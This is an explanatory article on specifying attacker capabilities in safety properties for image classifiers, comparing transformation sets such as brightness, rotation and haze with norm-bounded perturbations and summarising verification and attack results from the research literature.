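# Specifying attacker capabilities in safety properties for vision classifiers with realistic image transformations

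## What is a safety property for an image classifier?

A safety property for an image classifier requires the classifier's output to meet a given condition for every image in a given set. For example, a developer might require a road-sign classifier to still return "stop" when the photograph of a stop sign is slightly darker than usual. Researchers in machine learning and in formal verification (the branch of computer science that proves facts about programs) write these properties mathematically, so that a computer can search for an exception or prove that none exists. The choice of image set determines which changes to the picture the property covers, whether they are made by an attacker or caused by bad weather.

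### Images, classifiers and adversarial examples

To a computer, a grey-scale photograph is a grid of whole numbers, one per pixel, from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Inception-v3, a widely studied image-recognition network, takes colour pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, so each input is a list of 268,203 numbers. Many papers divide the values by 255 to put them between 0 and 1, which matters when comparing the sizes of changes across papers.

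A classifier is a function that takes such a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which apply a long sequence of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. A training program has adjusted the constants in these steps to fit a large collection of labelled examples. The network computes a score for every label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score. The score for "stop" may be far above the others or only slightly above them, and a change to the image alters the result only if another label's score becomes the highest.

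Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that changes too small to see could make a network consistently misclassify a picture, as Goodfellow (2018) recounts in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made Inception-v3 misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which moves a value by one step out of 255.

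An adversarial example is an input designed to make the classifier err. Goodfellow, who coined the term, does not require the change to be small. He counts his own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a vision model tagged only as "material", because he deliberately looked for a confusing setting. The input does not have to fool the classifier either, so researchers can speak of an error rate on adversarial examples. The changes can also be physical. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes an attack in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs to fool a sign classifier.

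### An input set and an output condition

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, define a specification as a pair of conditions, one on the network's input and one on its output. The input condition picks out a set of images, and the network satisfies the specification if its output for every image in that set meets the output condition. Other authors call the two conditions the precondition and the postcondition.

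For the stop sign, take one photograph x. The input set could consist of every picture that results from subtracting the same whole number d, between 0 and 30, from all the pixel values, with anything below zero set to zero. The output condition is that "stop" has the highest score. In symbols, with f for the classifier:

f(max(x − d, 0)) = "stop" for every d in {0, 1, …, 30}

If the classifier returns "speed limit" at d = 17, the property is false regardless of the results at the other thirty values, and the picture at d = 17 is a counterexample. Such a property is local because it covers only versions of one photograph, while a global property would cover all possible inputs.

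Changes in brightness can make traffic sign classifiers less accurate. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) separates dark photographs of German traffic signs from bright ones and reports that ordinary classifiers reached only about 50% accuracy across the change from night-time to daytime pictures. Classifiers trained with simulated brightness changes did 10 to 20% better. Because the change was so large, these figures do not measure how often slight dimming causes an error.

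Ren and colleagues, like many others, use an output condition that requires the network to give the transformed picture the same label as the original, even if that label is wrong. A classifier therefore satisfies the property if it labels a photograph of a stop sign "yield" and labels every darker version "yield" too. To require correctness, the condition must specify the label "stop", which means a person must have labelled the photograph.

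### Why the full correct behaviour cannot be written down

A complete specification for a sorting program is that the output contains the same entries as the input, in ascending order. A complete specification for a sign classifier would have to determine, for every possible grid of numbers, whether the grid shows a stop sign. Anyone who had such a rule could run it instead of the network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the traditional view that developers turn to machine learning when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm for computing one from the other. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) similarly describes the network's purpose as approximating a mapping that is not otherwise available.

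A partial property relates outputs to one another, so it doesn't have to define what a stop sign is. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car. Specifying the car's behaviour completely would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver, but a developer can easily require that the steering angle stay similar on the same road when the light changes. Similarly, a speech recogniser should return the same words over different background noises. The paper also argues that properties should refer only to inputs and outputs, because the network's internal states are opaque even to its designers and many different states can lead to acceptable results.

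*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) argues that properties defined around labelled reference pictures cover only the neighbourhoods of those pictures. A new photograph of a stop sign, taken from a different position, may lie outside all of them.

Sources also differ on how easy the partial properties are to write. Pei and colleagues call them intuitive, while the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) counts finding the right properties among the hardest and least discussed problems in the field. Both can be right, because "same label in dimmer light" is easy to think of, but choosing 30 steps of dimming over 60, or deciding whether to combine dimming with blur, takes knowledge of cameras and streets. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), verification research has concentrated on a narrow class of properties, above all local robustness, which requires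 the label to stay the same under small changes to one input.

### The threat model

In security research, a threat model is a set of assumptions about an attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide these assumptions into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, where capabilities are the actions the attacker may take. They argue that without these assumptions, a claim that a classifier is robust tends to be either impossible to refute or trivially false.

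An attacker may want the classifier to make any mistake or one particular mistake. As Goodfellow points out, an intruder at a face-recognition door benefits only if the system mistakes him for someone with access. Researchers call an attack that aims for a chosen wrong label targeted, and one that aims for any error untargeted.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where he knows the whole model including its constants, to black-box, where he can at most submit images and see the results. Vassilev and colleagues call everything in between "gray-box". Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows the defence fully, following Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography that security must not depend on keeping the design secret.

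The attacker's permitted actions need a limit, because otherwise the attacker could flip bits in the network's stored constants or alter the picture so much that it no longer shows a stop sign. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists six attacker capabilities, including control over the training data and over the source code. Changing a picture before it reaches a finished classifier requires only control over the test data. Security researchers call this an evasion attack.

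A safety property's input set defines the attacker's permitted actions, and its output condition defines the attacker's goal. For example, "the label stays 'stop'" rules out every mistake, while "the label never becomes 'speed limit'" rules out only one targeted mistake. The property does not include the attacker's knowledge, because a condition that holds for every picture in the set holds no matter how the attacker chooses among them.

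A classifier may never face a real attacker. Carlini and colleagues note that adversaries may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars, for example. They still recommend testing against a powerful imagined adversary, because a system that withstands one will probably also withstand random events.

### Measuring the size of a change

A common way to limit the permitted actions is to cap the distance between the changed picture and the original. Carlini and Wagner describe three widely used distance measures, all called norms. For example, if a picture has two pixels with values 100 and 150, and these change to 103 and 146, the differences are +3 and −4.

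- L0 counts the pixels that changed. Here it is 2.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences: √(3² + 4²) = 5.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel: max(3, 4) = 4.

The measures can rank changes differently, as two more alterations of the same picture show.

| Changed picture | Differences | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
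| (103, 146) | +3, −4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| (100, 158) | 0, +8 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| (70, 120) | −30, −30 | 2 | 42.4 | 30 |

Changing one pixel by 8 is the smallest of these changes under L0, but it is larger than the change of +3 and −4 under L2 and L-infinity. If pixel values are on a scale from 0 to 1, the L2 and L-infinity distances are divided by 255 and the L0 distances don't change.

A norm ball is the set of all images within a chosen distance, usually written epsilon, of the original. Under the L-infinity norm, the attacker may change every pixel, each by at most epsilon. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance measure perfectly matches human judgement of similarity, and researchers disagree about whether small pixel changes are the right ones to guard against.

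### Testing, attack and verification

A developer can begin checking the stop-sign property by testing, which means trying some of the inputs. If she runs the classifier at d = 0, 10, 20 and 30, she gets "stop" four times and misses the failure at 17. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) calls testing necessary but not sufficient. Testing can miss rare failures even with many trials. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure.

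An attack is a deliberate search for a failure. A white-box attacker can compute how each pixel affects the classifier's scores and change the pixels in the direction that most favors a wrong label. If the search succeeds, the image it finds disproves the property, but a failed search doesn't prove the property, because the attack may have been too weak. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed three new attacks and found adversarial examples for 100% of the images on networks trained that way.

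Verification tries to prove that no picture in the set fails, while an attack searches for one that does. An attack that succeeds gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest successful change, and a proof gives a lower bound. For example, if an attack finds a successful change of size 5 and a proof shows that no change up to size 2 succeeds, the smallest successful change is larger than 2 and at most 5.

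A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, returns "proved", a counterexample or "unknown". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual competition, in which each problem consists of a property, a network and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong result loses 150. The organisers generally do not know the right result in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only with a valid counterexample.

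Rounding complicates even that check. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that exceeded the property's limits by a small tolerance. This enlarged the input set, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted the version with looser limits. In 2026 the organisers required the input to lie exactly within the set.

### Sound and complete verifiers

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define the two qualities by which researchers judge a verifier. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it reports every true property as proved. It needs both, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless, and one that always returned "proved" would be complete but dangerous. An attack can be used as a verifier by having it report "proved" whenever its search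 finds no counterexample. Szász and colleagues class this as complete, since a true property has no counterexamples, but it is not sound.

Many sound verifiers give up completeness for speed. They calculate a range that is guaranteed to contain the lead of "stop" over its nearest rival, but that range may be wider than the true one. Suppose the true lead, over all the darkened pictures, runs from 0.4 to 2, and the verifier calculates a range of −0.2 to 3. The property is true, but the verifier cannot exclude a negative lead. *FAME* (2026) calls this a "don't know" state, and Dolcetti and colleagues call such results false alarms. Methods that are both sound and complete exist for common kinds of network. They often split the problem into smaller cases until each one yields a definite result, but the number of cases can grow so large that the verifier runs out of time.

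A proof must also apply to the network as deployed. Verifiers usually treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, but the deployed network computes with limited precision, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In one standard number format and rounding mode, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 equals 1. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden switches that react to such differences, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. Their attacker can design the network itself, a far stronger capability than dimming a photograph. Still, a buyer who receives a network with a proof would need to know which hardware and arithmetic the proof covers.

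## How does a set of transformations describe an attacker?

In the stop-sign example, the attacker could only darken a photograph, by up to 30 steps. Pei and colleagues turned this way of limiting an attacker into a general framework. Their attacker applies a fixed operation to the picture, such as a rotation, and chooses only its setting, such as the angle. The attacker cannot edit individual pixels. The developer who writes the property decides which operation and which settings to allow.

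### The parts of the framework

A property in this framework has four parts:

- The model f takes an input x and returns an output. A classifier returns a label, while a regression model returns a number, such as a steering angle.
- The transformation T(x; c) turns the image x into another image. The parameter c controls the change.
- The parameter range C contains every value that c may take. For rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, C is the interval from −2 to 2.
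- The property checker P examines the model's output on the transformed image and returns true if the output is acceptable.

A model is locally safe for an image x if P accepts its output on every permitted version of x:

P(f(T(x; c))) is true for every c in C

A classifier is globally safe if it is locally safe for every possible input. T and C together describe what the attacker may do, and P describes what the developer wants to prevent. P can be almost any test. For example, Pei and colleagues suggest checking that a self-driving car does not crash.

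Their experiments use two particular checkers. Let f(x, k) stand for the k labels that the classifier scores highest on x. A classifier is k-safe for x if its top label after any permitted transformation is among its top k labels before the transformation:

f(T(x; c), 1) ⊆ f(x, k) for every c in C

With k = 1, the label must never change. The checker for regression uses a tolerance t. A model is t-safe for x if its output never moves by more than t:

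|f(T(x; c)) − f(x)| ≤ t for every c in C

For example, if a driving network steers 4 degrees to the right on a picture of a road and the tolerance t is 2 degrees, it must steer between 2 and 6 degrees to the right on every transformed version. One network that Pei and colleagues tested went from 4 degrees to 44 when a mask covered part of the picture.

Global safety is much harder to achieve than local safety, and with k = 1 it can be impossible for any useful classifier. Suppose the attacker may darken a picture by one step, with values below 0 becoming 0. A globally safe classifier must give every picture the same label as its slightly darker version. That version is also a possible input, so it must have the same label as an even darker one. Every picture becomes completely black after at most 255 steps, so all pictures must have the same label. Pei and colleagues check only local properties.

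### A worked example

For example, suppose a grey-scale picture has four pixels, with the values 1, 120, 200 and 254, and the attacker may change its brightness by any whole number c from −3 to 3. The transformation T adds c to every pixel, and results below 0 become 0 while results above 255 become 255. The classifier ranks "stop" highest on the original picture, then "yield", then "no entry". The table shows the seven resulting pictures with made-up labels.

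| c | Pixel values | Top label | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0, 117, 197, 251 | stop | pass | pass |
| −2 | 0, 118, 198, 252 | yield | fail | pass |
| −1 | 0, 119, 199, 253 | stop | pass | pass |
| 0 | 1, 120, 200, 254 | stop | pass | pass |
| 1 | 2, 121, 201, 255 | stop | pass | pass |
| 2 | 3, 122, 202, 255 | stop | pass | pass |
| 3 | 4, 123, 203, 255 | yield | fail | pass |

The classifier is not 1-safe for this picture, because c = −2 and c = 3 both produce violations. It is 2-safe, because "yield" was its second choice for the original. If the label at c = 3 had been "no entry", the classifier would have been 3-safe but not 2-safe.

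Raising k therefore makes a property easier to satisfy. Pei and colleagues found that violations dropped sharply when they raised k from 1 to 2, and usually dropped less with further increases.

The list of top labels is a crude measure of how serious an error is. ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, gave one dog photograph the top five labels Eskimo dog, Siberian husky, malamute, Norwegian elkhound and Pembroke. After a change in contrast, the network's top label was Cardigan. This counts as a violation even for k = 5, although Pembrokes and Cardigans are both Welsh corgis. But in the four-pixel example, the checker with k = 2 accepts "yield" for a stop sign, a mistake that could cause a crash.

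### Twelve transformations

VeriVis, a tool by Pei and colleagues, checks properties for twelve transformations in three groups. Local filters compute each new pixel from a square of pixels around it. Changes of pixel value treat each pixel separately, and geometric changes mostly move pixels.

| Group | Transformation | What it does | Parameter | Range tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local filters | Average smoothing | takes the average of the square | width of the square in pixels | 2 to 10 |
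| | Median smoothing | takes the middle value of the square | width of the square | 3, 5, 7 or 9 |
| | Erosion | takes the darkest value in the square | width of the square | 2 to 5 |
| | Dilation | takes the brightest value in the square | width of the square | 2 to 5 |
| Pixel values | Contrast | multiplies every pixel by c | gain | 0.5 to 2 |
| | Brightness | adds c to every pixel | bias | −100 to 100 |
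| Geometric | Occlusion | lays a fixed mask over part of the picture | position of the mask's corner | anywhere in the picture |
| | Rotation | turns the picture around its centre | angle | −2 to 2 degrees |
| | Shear | slants the picture | horizontal and vertical proportion | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| | Scale | stretches or shrinks the picture | horizontal and vertical factor | 0.99 to 1.01 |
| | Translation | shifts the picture | horizontal and vertical distance in pixels | −10 to 10 |
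| | Reflection | mirrors the picture | direction | horizontal, vertical or both |

A parameter can be a single number or a pair. Shear, for example, has two proportions, a and b, which the attacker sets independently. It moves the pixel at position (i, j) to (i + j·a, i·b + j). In a picture 299 pixels wide, a proportion of 0.01 moves a pixel by at most about 3 positions.

The ranges for brightness and rotation include the unchanged picture, at c = 0, but the ranges for the local filters start at 2 or 3 and don't include it. With k = 1 this doesn't affect the result, because a classifier always agrees with itself on the unchanged picture, but it can affect the result of a checker that uses the true label.

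Developers can also add transformations. Pei and colleagues simulated fog by blurring a picture of fog and laying it over the photograph, with the strength of the blur as the parameter. T can also be a sequence of transformations, or a neural network trained to imitate a change such as rain. The definitions of safety stay the same, but checking whether a classifier meets them may become harder. VeriVis relies on pixel values and positions being whole numbers, so that a continuous range of angles produces only finitely many different pictures.

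### Attacks limited by a norm

Norm-bounded attacks fit the same framework. The transformation is

T(x; c) = x + c

where c is a list of numbers with one entry for every number in the image. C contains every such list whose norm is within the budget epsilon. With this T and C, 1-safety is local robustness within a norm ball.

For the two-pixel picture (100, 150) with an L-infinity budget of 1 and whole-number changes, C contains nine pairs, from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), so the attacker can produce nine pictures. If he may only change the brightness by −1, 0 or 1, he must add the same number to both pixels, so he can produce three: (99, 149), (100, 150) and (101, 151). On an input to Inception-v3, a brightness change has one parameter, while a norm-bounded attack has 268,203.

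### Ordering attackers by inclusion

If a developer enlarges C and changes nothing else, every violation in the old range remains, and the new values may add more. The property therefore never becomes easier to satisfy, and a proof for the larger range also covers the smaller one. The classifier in the four-pixel example is 1-safe for shifts from −1 to 1 but not for shifts from −2 to 2, so it cannot be 1-safe for any range that extends further. When Pei and colleagues widened the rotation range for one driving network from ±2 degrees to ±3 degrees, the average number of violations rose from 1,360.5 to 3,573.1.

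The percentage of violations can still fall. One of the five shifts from −2 to 2 (20%) causes a violation. Extending the range to −3 adds a harmless shift, which lowers the percentage to about 17%. Local safety does not depend on this percentage, since a single violation makes the property false.

*PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) orders attackers in the same way. It describes an attacker by the set of all image pairs (x, y) for which the attacker can turn x into y. One attacker is stronger than another if its set includes all of the other's pairs. An attacker who can only return each image unchanged is equivalent to no attacker. The paper proves that a classifier's expected error is at least as high against the stronger attacker as against the weaker one, because the stronger attacker can cause every misclassification that the weaker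 one can.

This comparison also works across different transformations, because it concerns the images each attacker can produce. A brightness shift between −3 and 3 changes no pixel by more than 3, so the resulting images all lie in the L-infinity ball with a budget of 3, and a proof for that ball also covers the brightness shifts. But many attackers cannot be ranked this way. If one attacker can rotate an image by 2 degrees and another can brighten it by 100 steps, neither can produce all of the other's images, and a classifier may withstand either one and fail against the other.

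### What "for every c" covers

As with any safety property, local safety does not depend on what the attacker knows or how many tries they get. If the property is true, an attacker fails whether they can query the classifier only ten times or have time to try every value in C. The property also holds if a loose camera mount sets the angle by accident.

A test at one strength does not cover weaker changes. In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) added haze to pictures at levels between 0 and 1. One network labelled a truck correctly at 0.05, as an automobile at 0.0723, correctly again at 0.18 and as a bird at 0.365. A formal verifier found the failure at 0.0723, but a search that tested individual levels missed it and found the one at 0.365. A property requiring the correct label at every level up to 0.3 would be false, even though the network passes at 0.2.

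The same quantifier limits what a violation shows. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that definitions of this kind state only that a harmful input exists, and that finding it may be computationally infeasible. A violation therefore doesn't prove that an attacker with ten queries would succeed, because finding the one harmful angle might take far more.

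The proof also applies only to one fixed model, f. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) ask whether the attacker or the defender moves first, and whether the game is repeated. Here the defender moves first by fixing f, and the attacker responds. Retraining the network changes f, so the developer would then need a new proof.

### Cost, detection and the starting image

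The framework does not represent how much effort or money an attack takes. It treats every value in C as equally available to the attacker, even if one requires a can of spray paint and another requires moving the signpost. It also does not measure damage, because P only returns true or false. *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) defines the risk of operating a model as the probability of damage multiplied by its expected size, but a violation provides neither number.

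The developer can account for detection only through the choice of C. If a guard would notice a sign tilted by more than 10 degrees, the developer can exclude larger angles. This assumes that smaller tilts always go unnoticed and that the attacker cannot use larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues describe attackers with different needs for secrecy. Some must make changes that no human can notice, some need only an input that looks genuine, and others can submit any input.

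They also ask whether the attacker can choose the starting image. A local property fixes the starting image x, which suits a vandal who has to work with a particular road sign. But a proof about one photograph gives little protection against someone who can start with any cat picture and needs only one that the classifier will mistake for a dog. Pei and colleagues tested MobileNet, a small image-recognition network, with four of their transformations, and on average only 31.7% of the photographs had no violation, so an attacker with a free choice could pick one of the others.

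### Stability and correctness

A consistently wrong classifier can satisfy k-safety, just as it can satisfy the output condition that Ren and colleagues use. Suppose the four-pixel picture actually shows a yield sign. The classifier then mislabels the original and four of the six altered versions. With k = 1, the checker flags only the pictures at c = −2 and c = 3, the two that the classifier labels correctly. With k = 2, the checker flags no pictures.

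A checker that used the true label y would instead require f(T(x; c)) = y. It would accept the pictures at −2 and 3 and report violations at the other five values, including c = 0. MobileNet's top label was wrong for 29.3% of the test images that Pei and colleagues used. Any of these images would fail a true-label check if C included the unchanged picture, but they can still count as verified under 1-safety.

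Diochnos and colleagues distinguish three definitions of a successful attack. With x′ for the changed picture, they are:

- prediction change, where the label of x′ differs from the classifier's own label for x;
- corrupted instance, where the label of x′ differs from the true label of x;
- error region, where the label of x′ differs from the true label of x′.

The definitions agree if the classifier is right about the original image and the transformation doesn't alter what the image shows. They can disagree about a mirrored road sign, for example. Mirroring turns a left arrow into a right arrow, so a classifier that labels both images correctly changes its answer. This is a successful attack under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, although the classifier has made no mistake.

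The opposite can also happen, as Diochnos and colleagues show with rules on lists of zeros and ones. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when five particular entries are all 1, but the classifier has learned to require those five and 45 others. In a random list, about 25 of those 50 entries are 0. The attacker must flip all of these zeros to change the classifier's answer from "no" to "yes", so the classifier looks very robust under prediction change. But he needs at most six flips to make it wrong. Setting the five important entries to 1 makes the right answer "yes", and the classifier usually still answers "no". If it answers "yes", one more flip is enough.

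Diochnos and colleagues therefore recommend the error-region definition, but it requires knowing the true label of every changed picture. For that reason, *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) calls it typically not measurable and uses the corrupted-instance definition instead. The prediction-change definition needs no human labels, so it is practical for large collections of unlabelled pictures. If a person has confirmed the label of the original and the permitted changes preserve the content, 1-safety also guarantees correctness.

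### Other notations

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, define nearly the same property in different symbols. They call the network CNN, the image im, the parameter d and its range D. A network is locally transformationally robust if

CNN(T[d](im)) = CNN(im) for every d in D

This property is called 1-safety. The experiments used only images that the network had labelled correctly, so for changes that preserve the content, the property also required correct answers. Contrast and brightness form one transformation with two parameters, so the attacker can change both at once.

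Kouvaros and Lomuscio allow pixel values to be any real numbers, while Pei and colleagues round them to whole numbers, which makes it possible to try every distinct image. Kouvaros and Lomuscio nevertheless describe VeriVis as a heuristic search that can miss violations, although they had no access to the tool.

Paterson and colleagues write g(X, ε) for a set of transformed pictures instead of a single one. For formal verification, this set contains the versions of X at every level from 0 to ε. Here ε is the strength of the change on a scale from 0 to 1, and not a norm budget. For haze, each pixel becomes

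x′ = (1 − ε)·x + ε·(colour of the haze)

Their tool searches for the level at which the classifier begins to fail, rather than starting from a fixed range. It repeatedly halves the interval that contains this level. It also compares the classifier's answers with the true label of the original picture, so a classifier that is consistently wrong fails at once.

Using the true label has a drawback at high levels of haze. At ε = 1 every picture is a single solid colour and no longer shows a sign. Two of the networks that Paterson and colleagues tested on speed-limit signs labelled this blank picture as one particular speed limit. Signs with that limit therefore appeared almost immune to haze.

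## How do transformation sets differ from norm-bounded perturbations?

A norm ball and a transformation set both contain altered versions of one original image, but they differ enormously in size and often share few images. A classifier can therefore correctly label an image under every small change to its pixels and still mislabel it when the camera tilts.

### How many pictures each set contains

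A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image-recognition networks, consists of 150,528 numbers. An L-infinity budget of 8 steps out of 255 lets the attacker independently set each number to any of 17 values, from 8 below the original to 8 above it. The budget therefore allows up to 17 to the power of 150,528 pictures, a number with more than 185,000 digits. The count is lower for pictures with very dark or very bright pixels, because values cannot go below 0 or above 255.

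A brightness shift between −100 and 100 gives only about 200 pictures. Of the twelve transformations that Pei and colleagues tested, shear can produce the most pictures at this size, but no more than 250,000.

Widening the parameter range does little to close this gap, because a brightness attacker still sets one number while a norm-bounded attacker sets 150,528. Doubling the brightness range roughly doubles the number of possible pictures. Doubling the L-infinity budget from 8 to 16 raises the number of options for each value from 17 to 33, which multiplies the number of possible pictures by (33/17)^150,528.

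### The shape of each set

Each picture can be treated as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. In that space, an L-infinity ball is a box around the original picture, and an L2 ball is a sphere around it. Brightness shifts follow a line that bends where pixels reach 0 or 255. Rotations follow a winding path, because turning the picture changes which part of it each pixel shows.

Norm balls are also convex, meaning that a blend of any two images in the ball is in the ball too, but the set of an image's rotations doesn't have this property. For example, blending a sign tilted 10 degrees left with one tilted 10 degrees right gives two faint, overlapping signs, which no rotation of the original looks like.

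Finally, a norm ball has the same shape around every image, apart from the limits on pixel values at 0 and 255, while a transformation set depends on what the image shows. Moving the camera slightly in front of a blank wall doesn't change the image, but in front of a striped wall it can change every pixel.

### Neither set contains the other

For example, suppose a picture consists of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, and the pattern continues beyond the frame. If the camera shifts sideways by one pixel, the columns swap colors. Each of the 150,528 values changes by 255, the largest change possible. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the L2 distance is √150,528, or about 388, the maximum for two pictures of this size. A person would hardly notice the shift.

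The table compares this shift with three changes to a grey picture in which every value is 100. The norm-bounded attacker may change each value by up to 8 (an L-infinity bound), another may change the brightness by up to 100 steps, and a third may shift the picture by up to 10 pixels.

| Change | L-infinity (steps) | L2 (0-to-1 scale) | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 8 to every value | 8 | 12.2 | norm-bounded and brightness attackers |
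| Add 8 to half the values, subtract 8 from the rest | 8 | 12.2 | norm-bounded attacker only |
| Add 100 to every value | 100 | 152 | brightness attacker only |
| Shift the striped picture by one pixel | 255 | 388 | shifting attacker only |

The second and third rows show that neither the ball nor the brightness range contains the other. Of the 201 whole-number brightness shifts from −100 to 100, only the 17 from −8 to 8 lie in the ball. A proof for the ball therefore covers slight dimming but not the larger drop in brightness at nightfall.

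The choice of norm also affects which changes an attacker can make. *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, a 2025 study described below, tests classifiers with an L-infinity budget of 4 steps and an L2 budget of 2. On a picture of this size, brightening every value by one step has an L2 size of about 1.5, and by two steps, about 3. The L2 attacker can therefore brighten the whole picture by only one step, but can turn a single pixel from black to white, which has an L2 size of about 1.7.

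### Why a larger ball does not help

Proving a property for an L-infinity ball large enough to contain all the rotations of an image can mean proving it for every possible image. A sign with black letters on white has sharp edges, so rotating it by one degree can put a white pixel where a black one was. To contain that rotation, the ball would need a radius of 255, which is the full range of pixel values.

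Even at half that radius, no classifier can satisfy the property and still distinguish a stop sign from a yield sign. Every pixel value from 0 to 255 is within 128 steps of 128, so a ball with radius 128 around any picture contains the uniform grey picture whose values are all 128. The balls around the two signs therefore both contain this grey picture, and a classifier that kept the correct label throughout each ball would have to label it both "stop" and "yield".

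Counterexamples from such a ball are also of little use, because a classifier that fails on the grey picture may still classify every rotated sign correctly. Verifiers for geometric changes therefore enclose the transformed pictures more tightly, for example with linear bounds on each pixel.

### Rotations and shifts as attacks

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) gave early evidence that the difference matters in practice in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's size in each direction. They tested networks on the standard datasets MNIST (small pictures of handwritten digits), CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The maximum shift was 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet.

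They compared three ways of searching for a harmful combination:

- Grid search tried 31 angles and 5 shifts in each direction, or 775 combinations in all.
- Gradient search began with a random combination and took 200 steps, each in the direction that most increased the classifier's error score.
- The random attack, called worst-of-10, tried ten random combinations and kept the worst.

The table gives the percentage of pictures the classifiers labelled correctly. "Norm-trained" means training included worst-case changes within an L-infinity ball, a method called adversarial training.

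| Collection and training | Unchanged | Gradient search | Worst-of-10 | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, norm-trained | 98.7 | 81.2 | 51.2 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR10, standard | 92.6 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR10, norm-trained | 80.2 | 33.2 | 19.4 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 |

Trying ten randomly chosen transformations lowered accuracy more than 200 gradient steps in every row of the table. Random search also needs only black-box access, while gradient search needs white-box access.

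Gradient search reliably finds some of the worst changes in a norm ball, but not among rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the error score against angle and shift and found many low peaks, with large flat regions on MNIST. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops there. The researchers suggest that the small number of parameters makes this problem worse. The angles that fooled a network also formed scattered groups instead of one continuous range, so a developer cannot infer from failures at 12 and 20 degrees that 16 degrees fails too.

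Pei and colleagues observed a similar gap for brightness. Trying every brightness value found up to 64.8 times as many violations as gradient search. That ratio doesn't show how often gradient search would miss every violation for a given picture.

Training against norm-bounded perturbations did not consistently protect classifiers from rotations and shifts. On CIFAR10, it raised accuracy under grid search from 2.8% to 6.0% but lowered accuracy on unchanged images by 12 percentage points. On MNIST, it made the classifier much more vulnerable, mostly because of shifts. Accuracy under the worst shift fell from 89.8% to 34.1%, while accuracy under the worst rotation barely changed. Engstrom and colleagues did not test a norm-trained network on ImageNet.

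Rotating a picture cuts off its corners and leaves black areas along the edges, so the networks might have lacked information. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues placed the pictures on a larger black canvas so that nothing was cut off. The accuracy of networks trained on these pictures still fell to 6.6% on CIFAR10 and 15.4% on ImageNet under grid search.

Training on the transformations themselves worked better. Adding random rotations and shifts to the training pictures gave an accuracy under grid search of 95.8% on MNIST and 58.9% on CIFAR10, but only 32.9% on ImageNet. The strongest defence combined training on the worst of ten random versions of each picture with a majority vote over the classifications of several random versions of each new picture. Its accuracy was 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR10 and 56% on ImageNet.

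These results are for networks from 2017 and an attacker with a very wide range. By comparison, Pei and colleagues allowed rotations of only 2 degrees. Grid search checks only the angles on its grid, so the true worst-case accuracies may be even lower.

### Does robustness carry over?

More recent experiments show that robustness to one kind of change sometimes transfers to another, but unevenly. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) compares networks trained against different attacks, including StAdv, which moves individual pixels by small distances that vary smoothly across the picture, and an attack that changes the colours. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

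| Trained against | Unchanged | L2 | L-infinity | StAdv | Recolouring | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 33.9 | 89.3 |
| L-infinity | 84.5 | 81.7 | 58.4 | 43.5 | 67.8 | 83.3 |
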